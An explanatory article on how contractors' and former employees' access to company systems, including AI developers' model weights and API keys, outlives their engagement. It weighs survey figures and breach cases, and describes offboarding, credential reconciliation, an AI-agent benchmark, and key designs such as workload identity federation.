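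Anthropic designed its security protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and says that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. An earlier version of its policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, defined a sophisticated insider as someone with lasting access to systems that process model weights, or the ability to request temporary access. A contractor who ran training jobs on those systems would have met that definition, and she would still have the same access after she left if the company forgot to close her cluster login.

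## How often access persists and how often it is abused

The risk from orphaned accounts and credentials depends on how often access survives a departure and how often somebody then misuses it. Security companies paid for most of the published figures, which vary widely, partly because some studies count people who left a job, some count organisations, and a few count credentials. For example, if a company revokes 19 of every leaver's 20 credentials, only 5% of the credentials still work, but 100% of the leavers still have some access.

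### What people who left a job report

Sagiss, a Texas company that sells IT and security services, published a survey of former employees on 20 October 2026 (*64% of Former Employees Could Still Reach Sensitive Company Data*, press release, IT Business Net, 2026). The polling platform Pollfish questioned 1,000 US adults in September who had left a job involving computers or company systems in the past five years. Of these, 79% reported that after leaving they could still use an account, a system or some other "access point" from the old job. Sensitive information was still within reach for 64%, most often customer data (29%) or financial records and payment systems (26%). For 30%, the access lasted more than a month or still works.

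The wording covers even brief, minor access, so a chat app that stayed open on someone's phone until the next morning counts as much as an administrator login that worked for a year. If the 30% is a share of all respondents, as the release suggests, access ended within a month for another 49%. "Access point" is also a loose term. Sagiss advises employers to change door codes when someone leaves, so some respondents may have counted those.

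Contract and temporary workers reported more leftover access than anyone else. Human Resources Director's *Offboarding gaps leave laid-off workers with system access* (2026) gives the figures for this group: 89% kept some access and 79% could still reach sensitive information. How far to trust the 89% depends on how many such workers took part. For a random sample, the margin of error is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

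Here p is the share and n is the size of the group. With 100 contract and temporary workers, the margin would be about 6 percentage points, and their share would still be somewhat above the average. With 50, the margin would be about 9 points, and the difference could be due to chance. The group also mixes freelance engineers with temporary receptionists. Still, one would expect a higher figure for people who often have no record in the human resources system.

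*Former workers' lingering workplace access leaves employers at risk* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Augmentt, another company that sells IT security products, surveyed a similar number of people and got a much lower figure.

| | Sagiss | Augmentt |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,000 US adults who left a job in the past five years | 1,007 employees who left a job in the past three years |
| Kept some access | 79% | 44% |
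| Believe they still have it | 12% | About 6% |

The 12% comes from Canadian HR Reporter's *Is offboarding an HR or IT responsibility?* (2026), which qualifies it with "as far as they know". The 6% follows from Augmentt's finding that the old login still works for 13% of the 44%.

A gap of 35 points between two samples of about 1,000 people is too large to be chance. Sagiss surveyed only people whose jobs involved computers or company systems, which would raise its figure, and its wording covers more kinds of access. Who chooses to answer an online poll may also matter. Together, the two surveys suggest only that a large minority of leavers, and perhaps most, notice some access that outlasts their job.

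Both also depend on what people remember and what they tried. The engineer might report an email account she saw on her phone but forget the download token in a script. Someone else might assume an old password still works without testing it. Among the people in Augmentt's survey who still had access, 16% said they could open an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, and 64% had not told their former employer.

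Sagiss and Augmentt both benefit if employers worry about these numbers, so each company has a reason to choose a broad question and put the highest percentage in the headline. The answers may still be true.

### What companies report

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, and HID, which sells identity products, surveyed 500 IT and security decision-makers in five countries, all at organisations with at least 150 employees. The FIDO Alliance's *Research Reveals 94% of Enterprises Claim They Can Revoke Employee Access* (2026) reports that 94% were confident they could revoke all of a leaver's physical and digital access within 24 hours, but 35% had experienced delays or failures in doing so during the past two years.

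The two answers can both be true, although the FIDO Alliance presents them as a gap between confidence and reality. A company that loses 300 people in two years and revokes one person's access late has had a failure, but it can still expect to revoke the next leaver's access on time. The 35% is the share of organisations with at least one problem, so it is weak evidence of how many leavers kept access.

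Publicity often blurs this distinction. *48% of Former Employees Still Have SaaS Access Months After Leaving* (2026) is an announcement by CloudEagle, which sells software for managing access. CloudEagle surveyed 1,000 chief information and security officers, not a sample of former employees, so the 48% is more likely to be the share of those executives who said that some former staff keep access. If so, a company where one leaver in 500 kept a login would count towards it.

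### Two widely quoted figures and their origins

Entro Security's *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity* gives a much more alarming number: 91% of former employees' tokens remain active. It states this in a single line, without a definition, and Entro sells software for managing machine credentials. NHIMG's *How should security teams handle SaaS offboarding when non-human identities are involved?* repeats the number as a reason to automate the cleanup.

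The original line was that 91% of the tokens "are never revoked". Entro Security (2024) changed this to "remain active" in the press release, but a token that expires without being revoked is no longer active. "Never" is also a problem, because a researcher can only find that a token hasn't been revoked yet, and the result will depend on how long after the person left the check takes place.

Entro drew on its customers' systems, other organisations' reports and surveys, and it acknowledges that its customers may not be typical. It does not specify which of these sources produced the 91% figure, how many tokens or former employees the figure covers, or when anyone checked them. Without these details, the figure is not useful even as a rough estimate.

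The claim that only 20% of organisations have a formal process for revoking API keys is better supported. *Current Challenges with Managing Permissions and API Keys* (2024) reports a June 2024 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which received 818 responses from IT and security professionals. It names the survey's sponsor as Astrix, a company that sells security for machine credentials.

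Resilient Cyber's *The State of Non-Human Identity (NHI) Security* reports that most organisations had an informal process, or a formal one that staff only partly followed, although people who quote the 20% tend to imply that the other 80% do nothing. The question was also about procedures, so the answers don't show how many keys survive. A ten-person start-up with no written procedure may delete keys more reliably than a bank that has one.

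In the same survey, nearly 40% of organisations took weeks or longer to offboard API keys. If the engineer's client were one of them, a key that should have stopped working on 30 June might still work in mid-July.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026), based on research commissioned by the security company Oasis Security, found that 24% of organisations took more than a day to revoke or replace a credential after a possible exposure. The apparent gain in speed over the older survey is not evidence of improvement, because the newer question was about suspected leaks. Staff treat those as emergencies, but they seldom treat the end of a contract that way.

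### Working credentials on web pages and GitHub

Researchers can test credentials directly instead of relying on people's memory. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) looked for credentials that website developers had accidentally exposed on public web pages. They scanned September 2025 copies of the landing pages of about 10 million websites, including the code each page loads in a visitor's browser, and found some 2 million strings that resembled credentials for 14 services. They then sent harmless requests to each service to check whether it accepted the credentials.

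Only 1,748 of the strings the tool flagged were working credentials, or 0.09%. Most of the rest were long strings, such as tracking numbers, that the tool had mistaken for GitHub tokens. The working credentials included 283 for AWS, 181 for OpenAI and 119 for GitHub. Demir and colleagues checked copies of the same pages up to five years old and found that the credentials had been exposed for 12 months on average. After they notified the organisations, about half of the exposed credentials were gone within two weeks.

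The 12-month average may be higher or lower than the typical exposure. A single snapshot catches a disproportionate number of long exposures, because a key that stays on a page for two years would appear in 24 monthly snapshots, while one removed after a month would appear in one. However, the average also leaves out any further exposure after the study, when every key was still working. The count of 1,748 keys is a minimum, because the study covers 14 services out of hundreds and only each site's front page.

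GitGuardian's 2026 data, cited in *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), show 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in public GitHub repositories in 2025, with an 81% rise in secrets for AI services. The data also include 24,008 secrets in AI agents' configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, of which 2,117, or about 9%, were valid. A count of leaked secrets can therefore be more than ten times the number of working credentials.

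Entro Security's *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*, based on data from the first half of 2025, reports that over 2% of active secrets are more than ten years old. Many of the people who created them must have left since. The share of all secrets created over ten years ago that still work could be much higher or lower, and calculating it would require a count of those that companies have already revoked.

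None of these measurements isolates contractors. A key found on a web page doesn't identify the person who created it, and a GitHub username doesn't show whether its owner was an employee or when a contract ended. Wiz's study of leading AI companies has the same limit. Many exposed keys also belong to applications that are still in use, so they aren't orphaned. A researcher would have to match each credential with a company's contract records to identify those left over from a contract, and outsiders can't see those records.

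### What former workers do with their access

In the Sagiss survey, 47% of all respondents had gone into a former employer's systems after leaving, even if only briefly. That is about 60% of those who said their access still worked. Human Resources Director lists the most common reasons as curiosity about what was still available (16%), retrieving personal files or contacts (14%) and helping a former colleague or finishing a handover (10%).

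Whether logging in after an engagement ends counts as abuse depends on the definition. The client may not have agreed to the access, and a former contractor who looks around may see customers' data. But a contractor who logs in to answer a colleague's question is doing something the client might have asked her to do. A definition that covers every login after the last day would group her with someone who deletes servers.

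Malice is rarer when people describe their own behavior. Password Manager's *4 in 10 workers hack former employer passwords for personal use* reports a July 2025 Pollfish survey of 1,200 US adults in full-time work. Of those who had used a former employer's accounts, 53% said they did it to save money, such as on subscriptions, and 2% said they intended to disrupt the company. If four in ten of the 1,200 had used such accounts, the 2% amounts to about ten people. Some respondents may also have chosen not to report sabotage, even in an anonymous poll.

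### Former insiders and outside attackers

The danger from a departed worker can be greatest in the first minutes after a dismissal, because the worker already holds the credential and knows which systems matter. An outside attacker has to obtain the credential first, perhaps from a leak at another company, and then find out what it opens. That takes time, and each extra month the credential works gives more people a chance to find it. The account's former user, who no longer checks it, is also unlikely to notice a strange login.

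An insider may need only minutes to do damage. Opexus, which supplies software to US government agencies, dismissed the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter on 18 February 2025. Federal prosecutors alleged that Muneeb began deleting databases within minutes and destroyed about 96 that held government information. At NCS and Cisco, the deletions came months after the person had left. Closing accounts at the end of the day would have been soon enough in those two cases, but at Opexus even an hour's delay after the meeting would have been too long.

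Maxwell Schultz, an IT contractor who lost his job in May 2021, regained access by impersonating another contractor to obtain new login credentials. According to US prosecutors, he then ran a script that reset about 2,500 passwords and locked out thousands of workers, which cost the company more than $862,000. He pleaded guilty in 2025. Revoking all his credentials on his last day would not have prevented this, because he used credentials that the company issued later without reliably checking who was requesting them.

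In the best-documented outsider case, the victim was a US state government organisation. It learned of the intrusion only after somebody found its documents on a dark web site that sells stolen data. CISA's *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee*, an advisory of February 2024 that the agency wrote with a partner body for state and local governments, reconstructs what happened:

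1. A network administrator left, and the organisation did not disable the account immediately.
2. The account's password turned up in public collections of leaked logins, probably after a separate breach.
3. The attacker used it to enter the organisation's private network. The account had no second factor.
4. On a server that the former employee had managed, the attacker probably found the stored password of a second administrator, whose account had wider powers.
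5. The attacker ran a series of queries against the central directory, all within 73 seconds, and collected lists of users and computers. These were the documents that later appeared for sale.

The second account also had administrator rights in the organisation's cloud environment, which held its sensitive systems. CISA found no sign that the attacker entered that environment. The confirmed damage was modest, but the forgotten account could have led the attacker to those systems. The organisation disabled the forgotten account, removed the second account's administrator privileges and reset every user's password.

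Illuminate Education, which supplies assessment software to US schools, lost much more. In 2021 a hacker entered its network with a former employee's administrator-level credentials, created new accounts and copied the personal information of millions of students, according to *The Ghost Of Employees Past* (2025), a summary of the case by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. California, Connecticut and New York alleged that the failure to turn off those credentials led directly to the breach. The company agreed to pay $5.1 million and to strengthen its access controls. Because the hacker had created new accounts, disabling the former employee's login after the attack began would not have locked the hacker out.

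The available figures don't show whether former workers or outsiders abuse orphaned credentials more often. In the FIDO Alliance and HID survey, 22% of respondents reported unauthorised access through orphaned or unrevoked credentials in the past two years, and 21% reported an insider threat, according to Security Management's *Complex, Siloed Physical–Digital Identity Management Creates Fragile Security Posture*. The first category includes outsiders as well as former workers, and a dismissed administrator who logs in with an old password could be counted in both categories. Court records don't show which is more common either, because prosecutors can charge a former worker whom the evidence identifies, while the attacker in CISA's case remains unidentified.

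### If most leftover access is never misused

For the typical leftover account, such as a guest login to a design tool, all this effort probably addresses a rare event. Millions of people change jobs every year and a large share of them keep some access, but only a small number of sabotage cases reach the courts. The surveys of motives also suggest that sabotage is rare.

It is weaker for a company as a whole, which has many such accounts at once. Suppose each leftover credential has a 0.1% chance of serious misuse in a year, and that the chances are independent:

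chance of at least one misuse = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each leftover credential had an independent 0.1% chance of being abused, the chance of at least one being abused would be about 5% with 50 credentials and 63% with 1,000. The 0.1% is invented, but any small risk per credential can add up this way.

Credentials also vary widely in how much access they give. The state government's attacker went from one old account to a second with wider powers, and at Klue a single GitHub token led to many customers' Salesforce records. An average over all leftover credentials doesn't show that a few like these account for most of the possible damage. Investigators wrote up both cases because they were serious, so the cases show what can happen but not how often.

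If most leftover access is harmless, a security team with limited time should start with former administrators' accounts and with keys that can change code or read customers' data, and leave guest accounts in a design tool for later. Low overall risk would still be a poor reason to leave an administrator's account open, since disabling it usually takes a few minutes.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate of abuse

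A rate would need two counts over the same period:

rate of abuse = leftover credentials misused ÷ leftover credentials in existence

Public data do not show how often contractors' access outlasts their engagements or how often it is abused. Companies fail to detect some misuse and do not disclose some of what they detect. The state organisation might never have known about its intruder if the stolen files had not gone on sale. Companies that announce a breach may not say whose credential the attacker used.

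The number of leftover credentials is just as unclear. Companies would presumably revoke the ones they knew about, so most of those that remain are uncounted. A token that works for a year also offers far more opportunity for misuse than one that works for an hour, so a proper rate would divide the number of misuses by the combined number of days that leftover credentials had worked.

The 22% from the FIDO Alliance and HID survey comes closest to a misuse rate for leftover credentials, but it is a share of respondents (about 110 of 500) and is equally consistent with very different rates per credential. If each of the 500 organisations had 20 leftover credentials over the two years, and each of the 110 had one misused, then 1.1% of the credentials were misused. If each organisation had 2,000, the rate was 0.011%.

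## Finding, revoking and replacing leftover credentials

Nobody can calculate how often leftover credentials are abused, but a company can list the ones a particular contractor holds and close them.

### An invented offboarding with 14 ways in

The following case is invented. The freelance engineer finishes her work for an AI developer at 5 p.m. on 30 June. She has 14 ways into its systems:

- six applications behind single sign-on, which end her sessions when SCIM deactivates her
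- one application behind single sign-on but without SCIM, where a session lasts 14 days
- a data-labelling tool she joined with her personal email address
- an administrator login she shares with four colleagues
- a deploy key for the evaluation code
- an SSH key that two servers accept
- a cloud key for the test data
- a Hugging Face token on her laptop
- a model API key that belongs to the organisation

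An administrator disables the contractor's central account at 5 p.m., which immediately ends her access to the six applications with SCIM. Unless someone revokes them, her other eight means of access still work the next morning. She last logged in to the application without SCIM at 9 a.m. on 30 June, so that session ends on 14 July. The remaining seven have no end date and could still work a year later.

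The table gives an order for closing the eight.

| Order | Way in | What ends it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared administrator login | Changing the password, second-factor seed and recovery codes; ending open sessions | Try the old password; look for accounts and keys the login created recently |
| 2 | SSH key | Deleting it from every key file on both servers; ending open connections | Search both servers for the public key; read the login records |
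| 3 | Hugging Face token | Revoking it for the organisation, then removing her as a member | Look up the token's status and the member list |
| 4 | Application without SCIM | Deactivating her account and ending her session in the application | Look for open sessions in her name |
| 5 | Labelling tool | Removing the account under her personal address | Search the member list for her name and every address she has used |
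| 6 | Cloud key | Moving the program to a new key, then deactivating and deleting the old one | Send a harmless request with the old key |
| 7 | Deploy key | Putting a new key on the server, then deleting the old one from the repository | Try to fetch the code with the old key |
| 8 | Model API key | Moving the scoring job to a new key, then deactivating the old one | Send a short request with the old key |

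The shared administrator login comes first because she could use it to undo the other steps, for example by creating herself a new account. The next four removals take minutes and shouldn't interrupt anybody else's work. The company's systems use the last three keys, so a colleague has to install a replacement before disabling each one. The replacements go on the servers that accept her SSH key, so she could read them if the colleague installed them while she could still log in.

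The company can prepare before 30 June by finding out where each key is in use. It can replace the keys without the engineer's help, even if she has left and can't be reached, as Deepgram points out for keys to its speech models. But if she is the only owner of a Deepgram project, she has to make somebody else an owner first, or the company has to ask Deepgram's support staff.

After a hostile dismissal, the company may have no time to install replacements. In that case, it disables all three keys immediately and accepts that some systems will fail. Deepgram advises creating new keys quickly and updating the most critical systems first.

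### Checking that access has ended

The surest way to check that an old credential no longer works is to try it. The last three keys are in the company's configuration files, so a colleague can send a harmless request with each. A colleague can also try to log in with the old administrator password.

It can't do this with the SSH key or the Hugging Face token, because the secret part exists only on the engineer's laptop, and nobody should ask her to send it. An administrator has to rely on records instead. Hugging Face hides revoked tokens from its list unless the administrator chooses to show them. It also hides token names unless the organisation requires approval for new tokens, so the "eval-download" token may be listed without its name.

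The example assumes that the six applications end sessions on deactivation, so a company should test them too before a real contractor leaves. It can create a test contractor account, log in to all six applications, disable the central account and reload each page.

Logs can show uses of a key that the tests missed. Deepgram lets an administrator filter the usage log by a key's identifier to see whether any system still sends requests with that key. If requests continue after the company has moved its own jobs to the new key, either somebody forgot a script or somebody else has a copy of the old key. Refused requests in July may come from a forgotten scheduled task on the engineer's laptop, so it makes sense to ask her about them before going to the police.

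The contractor will probably notice the revocations, because GitHub emails users when an administrator withdraws their authorisations or deletes their credentials, and Hugging Face emails the owner of a revoked token. If the company warns her beforehand, she won't mistake the messages for an attack.

### Finding credentials that nobody owns

The invented company knew all 14 ways in. Most companies have no such list, particularly for people who left years ago, and have to work backwards from their systems. The usual method is reconciliation, which means comparing the accounts and keys in each system with the people who currently work for the company:

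1. List everyone who works there now, including contractors, with their work, personal and agency email addresses and their usernames.
2. Export the accounts, tokens and keys from each system, with the owner, the creator and the date of last use where the system records them.
3. Match each owner to the list of current workers.
4. Investigate everything that has no match.

As a calculation, it is a subtraction:

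candidates = all accounts and keys − those whose owner currently works for the company

Unmatched accounts are only candidates for removal. Suppose a code platform has 71 accounts and 58 match the company's records. Of the other 13, nine belong to current workers whose personal addresses the company never recorded, two are for automated jobs, and two belong to people who have left. An administrator who removed all 13 would lock out nine colleagues and stop two jobs to close two orphaned accounts. Once the company records the nine addresses, next month's list of unmatched accounts will be much shorter.

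How an administrator finds a contractor's leftover keys depends on what the service discloses. Anthropic's key list shows no owner for workspace keys, but *List API Keys* describes a filter for the user who created a key, so an administrator can use it to find the workspace keys a contractor made. OpenAI's *Admin API Keys* includes an owner and a time of last use for each administrator key. GitHub lets enterprise owners export an overview of credentials as a spreadsheet file.

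Anthropic returns 20 keys at a time by default, so a script that lists keys but reads only the first page could miss most of a large company's keys. Searching one workspace at a time is worse because it misses the keys with the widest reach. According to Anthropic, keys that work across the whole organisation don't appear under any workspace filter.

### What reconciliation misses

Administrators can't reconcile tokens they can't see. An organisation without a paid Hugging Face plan has no list of its members' tokens, and GitHub doesn't show organisation owners classic tokens without SSO authorisation. The company can remove the member or block that type of token, but it can't check the tokens individually.

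An alias can make a current worker look like a leaver if the address isn't recorded, as in the example above. It can also make a leaver look like a current worker, for instance if the script accepts any address at the company's domain. The second Google account that the engineer could create as engineer+x@company.example would pass that test. A better script removes the plus sign and everything after it before matching. It also has to read the member lists of Slack and other applications, because such an account doesn't appear in the company's own list of Google users.

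IT can't export and compare the accounts in an application it doesn't know about. Invoices, expense claims and the list of outside applications that staff have connected to their work accounts can reveal some of these applications, but probably not a free labelling tool that the engineer signed up for with a personal email address.

The method also checks only whether a credential has a current owner, so it misses the shared administrator login and any key the engineer copied from a current colleague. The list of current workers may also be wrong, because it still includes a contractor who has stopped work if a manager extended her end date.

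### How well AI agents answer these questions

Each system records people differently, so reconciling the records takes a lot of tedious work, and several companies now offer AI agents to do it. In *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark*, Yavin, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) tested one made by their employer, Sola Security. ISPM stands for identity security posture management, the industry's name for checking who has access to what.

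The benchmark has 50 questions about a live business environment with eight connected platforms: AWS, Google Cloud, Okta, Microsoft's identity service, Google Workspace, GitHub, the database service MongoDB Atlas and the human resources system HiBob. About 20 questions concern people who have left or whose central account is inactive, such as which terminated external workers still have an active Okta account or GitHub membership, and which employees committed code after their termination date.

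An AI agent drafted the questions, each with a database query that would answer it. The researchers discarded drafts whose queries failed, two more agents criticised and refined the rest, and a human expert checked the final versions. Sola's agent then answered every question five times. Two language models compared each answer with the correct one and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. Each question's score was the most common of its ten marks.

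The researchers repeated the test with four models and varied how much information the agent received in advance. A schema describes the tables in a database. Sola's "security graph" maps records in one system to the corresponding records in another, such as an Okta user to an AWS role.

| Information given to the agent | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
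| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Schemas | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Schemas and graph | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Schemas and example queries | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The agent's best score was 0.78, with 60% of the questions fully right, 36% partly right and 4% wrong. It scored higher, 0.94, on whether its yes-or-no verdict was correct. So it usually recognised that some former workers still had access, but often got the list of people or the supporting details wrong. An administrator needs the complete list, because an answer that names nine of ten leavers leaves one account open.

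In Yavin and colleagues' tests, the schemas alone brought the biggest improvement for three of the four models, and for the fourth, Gemini, they helped as much as the example queries. Adding example queries to the schemas helped all four models more than adding the graph did. These scores don't support their claim that the largest gains came from the graph, which is part of Sola's product. A company could give its own agent the schemas without buying anything from Sola.

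The results also call for caution because Sola wrote the test, ran it on its own agent and used one of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a judge. The detailed results give GPT 5.5 a score of 0.74 with all the information, but the summary gives 0.69. Models released since then may score higher, but even a perfect score would cover only the eight connected platforms, which don't include the engineer's labelling tool. For now, such an agent is a reasonable way to draft the list of candidates, as long as somebody also checks for people it left out.

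### Whether a key should stop working when its creator leaves

Much of this searching is necessary because keys keep working after their creators leave. Some services prevent this by tying each key to its creator, while others let the organisation own the key, but both designs cause problems when someone leaves.

Tying a key to a person lets access end without anyone having to remember to revoke it. Anthropic recommends keys linked to a person or a service account so that they "don't accidentally outlive the people or workloads that own them", and it calls its older workspace keys legacy. Deepgram adds that the company can trace each key to its creator. Deepgram also limits a key to its creator's current role, so if an owner becomes an ordinary administrator, any key she made as an owner loses its owner permissions too.

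Tying a key to one person's access can interrupt a product when that person's contract ends. If an engineer's personal key runs a transcription service for customers, removing her from the project takes the service down. On Deepgram, even changing her role could break a job that needs the permissions she lost. If the organisation owns the key, people can leave or change roles without affecting customers.

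An organisation's key works for anyone who has copied it, and some services make copying very easy. Modular, which provides software for running AI models, lets anyone in a customer's organisation view and copy an organisation key at any time. A company using such a key has to assume that every former member has it.

Revoking a key in daily use is certain to cause an outage, but the company will notice within hours and can fix it. If the key is left active, misuse is unlikely, but the company may never discover that a former contractor has a working copy. This makes the two risks hard to compare. Continuity matters more when the key runs an important product and could do little harm in the wrong hands. If the key can change code or read customers' data, an outage is usually the smaller loss.

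Tying keys to the people who created them ends the engineer's access through her own keys when she leaves, but a colleague's key that she copied will work for as long as the colleague stays.

### Service accounts with rotation

The usual compromise is to give people personal keys for their own scripts and to run shared systems through service accounts, whose keys the company replaces regularly and whenever somebody who could have copied them leaves. Anthropic recommends this division between personal and service account keys. Hugging Face says its service accounts don't use up a paid seat, so for organisations already on its Enterprise plan, the main burden is the work of setting them up.

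Rotating a key without an outage requires a period in which both the old and new keys work. *Service accounts*, from ZenML, a maker of machine-learning pipeline software, describes a setting that keeps the old key active while a team updates its applications. This is convenient for routine rotation, but it extends the access of someone who has left. If the company replaces a key on 30 June and keeps the old one active for seven days, the engineer's copy works until 7 July. ZenML recommends replacing production keys every 90 days, which would be much too slow as the only response to a departure.

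Each service account also needs an owner. If only one engineer knew what "svc-eval-2" did and she has left, the account is orphaned too, and her colleagues may leave it alone for years because they are afraid of breaking something. Recording each account's purpose and owner prevents this, provided that somebody names a new owner when the old one leaves.

### Workload identity federation

A company can avoid the problem of copied keys by not using permanent keys. With workload identity federation, a workload (a program or automated job) proves where it is running and receives a token that soon expires.

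Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the set-up. An administrator registers an outside identity provider that Anthropic should trust, such as the company's cloud platform or GitHub's system for automated jobs. The administrator then creates a service account and writes a rule that specifies which jobs may use it. When the nightly scoring job starts:

1. The platform gives the job a signed identity token that describes it, for example by naming the repository it comes from.
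2. The job sends that token to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic checks the signature and compares the description with the rule.
4. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token for the service account.
5. The job uses the access token for its requests and repeats the exchange before it expires.

The access token's lifetime depends on the rule and on how long the platform's token remains valid:

lifetime = max(60 seconds, min(limit in the rule, 2 × time left on the platform's token))

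If the access token has the default limit of one hour and the platform's token has ten minutes left, the access token lasts 20 minutes. If the engineer copied the access token as she left at 5 p.m., it would stop working by 5:20. Copying the platform's token would usually not give her access, because by default Anthropic accepts a token with a unique identifier only once.

OpenAI offers a similar system with slightly stricter time limits. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, access tokens last at most an hour and never longer than the identity token the job presented, so the same job would get a token that lasts ten minutes.

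In the invented example, federation would replace the model API key and, if the program runs somewhere the cloud provider can recognise, the cloud key too. But it would make a forgotten SSH key more dangerous, because anyone who can run code in the right place on the server can obtain a new token. The SSH key could then give access to the model API as well as the server. Anthropic warns that federation is only as strong as the identity provider behind it.

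The rules can also let in more than the company intended. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* allows patterns that match, for example, every repository in a GitHub organisation. If a contractor could create a repository there, she could run a job in it and receive the token meant for the scoring job. OpenAI recommends exact matches for this reason, and also recommends regularly removing providers and rules that nobody uses.

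Switching to federation takes care because Anthropic's software libraries look for an ordinary API key first. If somebody leaves the old key in the server's settings, the job silently keeps using it, and the company may believe it has finished the change. Anthropic tells customers to check which credential the job uses, remove the old key from every place that supplies it, check again and only then delete the key. The engineer's copy works until the company deletes the key.

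A script that adds and removes OpenAI members still needs a permanent administrator key, because OpenAI doesn't accept federated tokens for its administrative interface. A job can also identify itself to OpenAI with a certificate, but OpenAI doesn't check whether the certificate's issuer has revoked it. If the engineer copied the certificate and its private key, an administrator would have to revoke the certificate and also either disable the rule that accepts it or stop trusting the authority that issued it.

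Federation suits jobs on platforms that can issue identity tokens, but a script on a contractor's laptop usually doesn't run on one. For human users, Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes an interactive login that also avoids a permanent key.

### Hugging Face Trusted Publishers

Trusted Publishers apply the same idea to model hubs. Suppose the company trains a model in a GitHub repository and publishes each new version on Hugging Face. Previously, the automated job needed a stored token with write permission. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, the replacement works like this:

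1. Somebody with write permission opens the model's settings on Hugging Face and names the GitHub repository that may publish it, preferably with the exact branch and the file that defines the job.
2. When the job runs, GitHub issues an identity token containing those details.
3. The job sends the token to Hugging Face and names the model it wants to update.
4. Hugging Face checks that every detail matches exactly and returns a token that can write to that one model for an hour.

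A leaked token of this kind is far less useful than an ordinary write token, which may cover several organisations and works until somebody revokes it. The job has no stored secret for a contractor to take.

The engineer might also leave a publisher behind. Anyone with write permission can add one, so before leaving she could add a repository from her own GitHub account, perhaps for a legitimate test. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, has the same feature, and its *Security model and considerations* explains that publishers belong to the project, so removing a user doesn't remove the publishers she registered. Hugging Face keeps publishers in the model's settings, so hers would probably survive her removal, and her repository could continue to replace the company's model after she had lost every token. PyPI advises maintainers to review all publishers whenever someone leaves.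 On Hugging Face, the audit log records when somebody adds one.

Access to the code also gives access to the model. PyPI warns that by default anyone who can commit freely to a repository can change the publishing job, and suggests requiring a named reviewer to approve each run. This protects the model against a leftover deploy key with write access, but someone has to be available to approve every release.

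Hugging Face also offers a read-only version that belongs to a user's account. It lets a job download gated models the user has permission to open, but not private models. If the engineer set it up for the company's job, the job depends on her account, as it would with her personal token. A service account's token is better suited to a job that downloads the company's own private models.

### Expiry dates, managed accounts and bans

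If a service doesn't support federation, an expiry date at least limits how long a forgotten key works. Some services let administrators set a maximum key lifetime. Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy* describes a limit that is off by default and applies only to keys created after it takes effect. If a company introduces a 90-day limit on 1 June, a key that an engineer made in May without an end date still works indefinitely. Someone has to replace the old keys by hand. After that, someone has to renew each key every 90 days, and a missed renewal causes an outage.

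When access belongs to a person, the company can set it to expire on the contract's end date. It can also ask a sponsor, the employee responsible for the contractor, to confirm regularly that the contractor still needs the access.

When a company manages a contractor's accounts, deactivating her central account can cut off more of her access. With Hugging Face's managed single sign-on (SSO), deactivating the engineer at the identity provider also deactivates her Hugging Face account. This requires the Enterprise Plus plan and Hugging Face's help with setup, and the engineer needs a separate account for her other clients. Managed SSO also supports outside collaborators, so a manager in a hurry may add her existing account that way instead, and the company then presumably doesn't control it. Deactivating her account also doesn't affect an organisation's key that she copied.

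A company can also ban personal tokens altogether, as Klue did on GitHub after its breach. The ban blocks even the tokens administrators can't see. Moving known scripts to service accounts or federation first will reduce failures on the day of the ban, and the company can use any remaining failures to find where forgotten tokens were in use. Someone still has to remove the engineer's SSH key and deploy key by hand.
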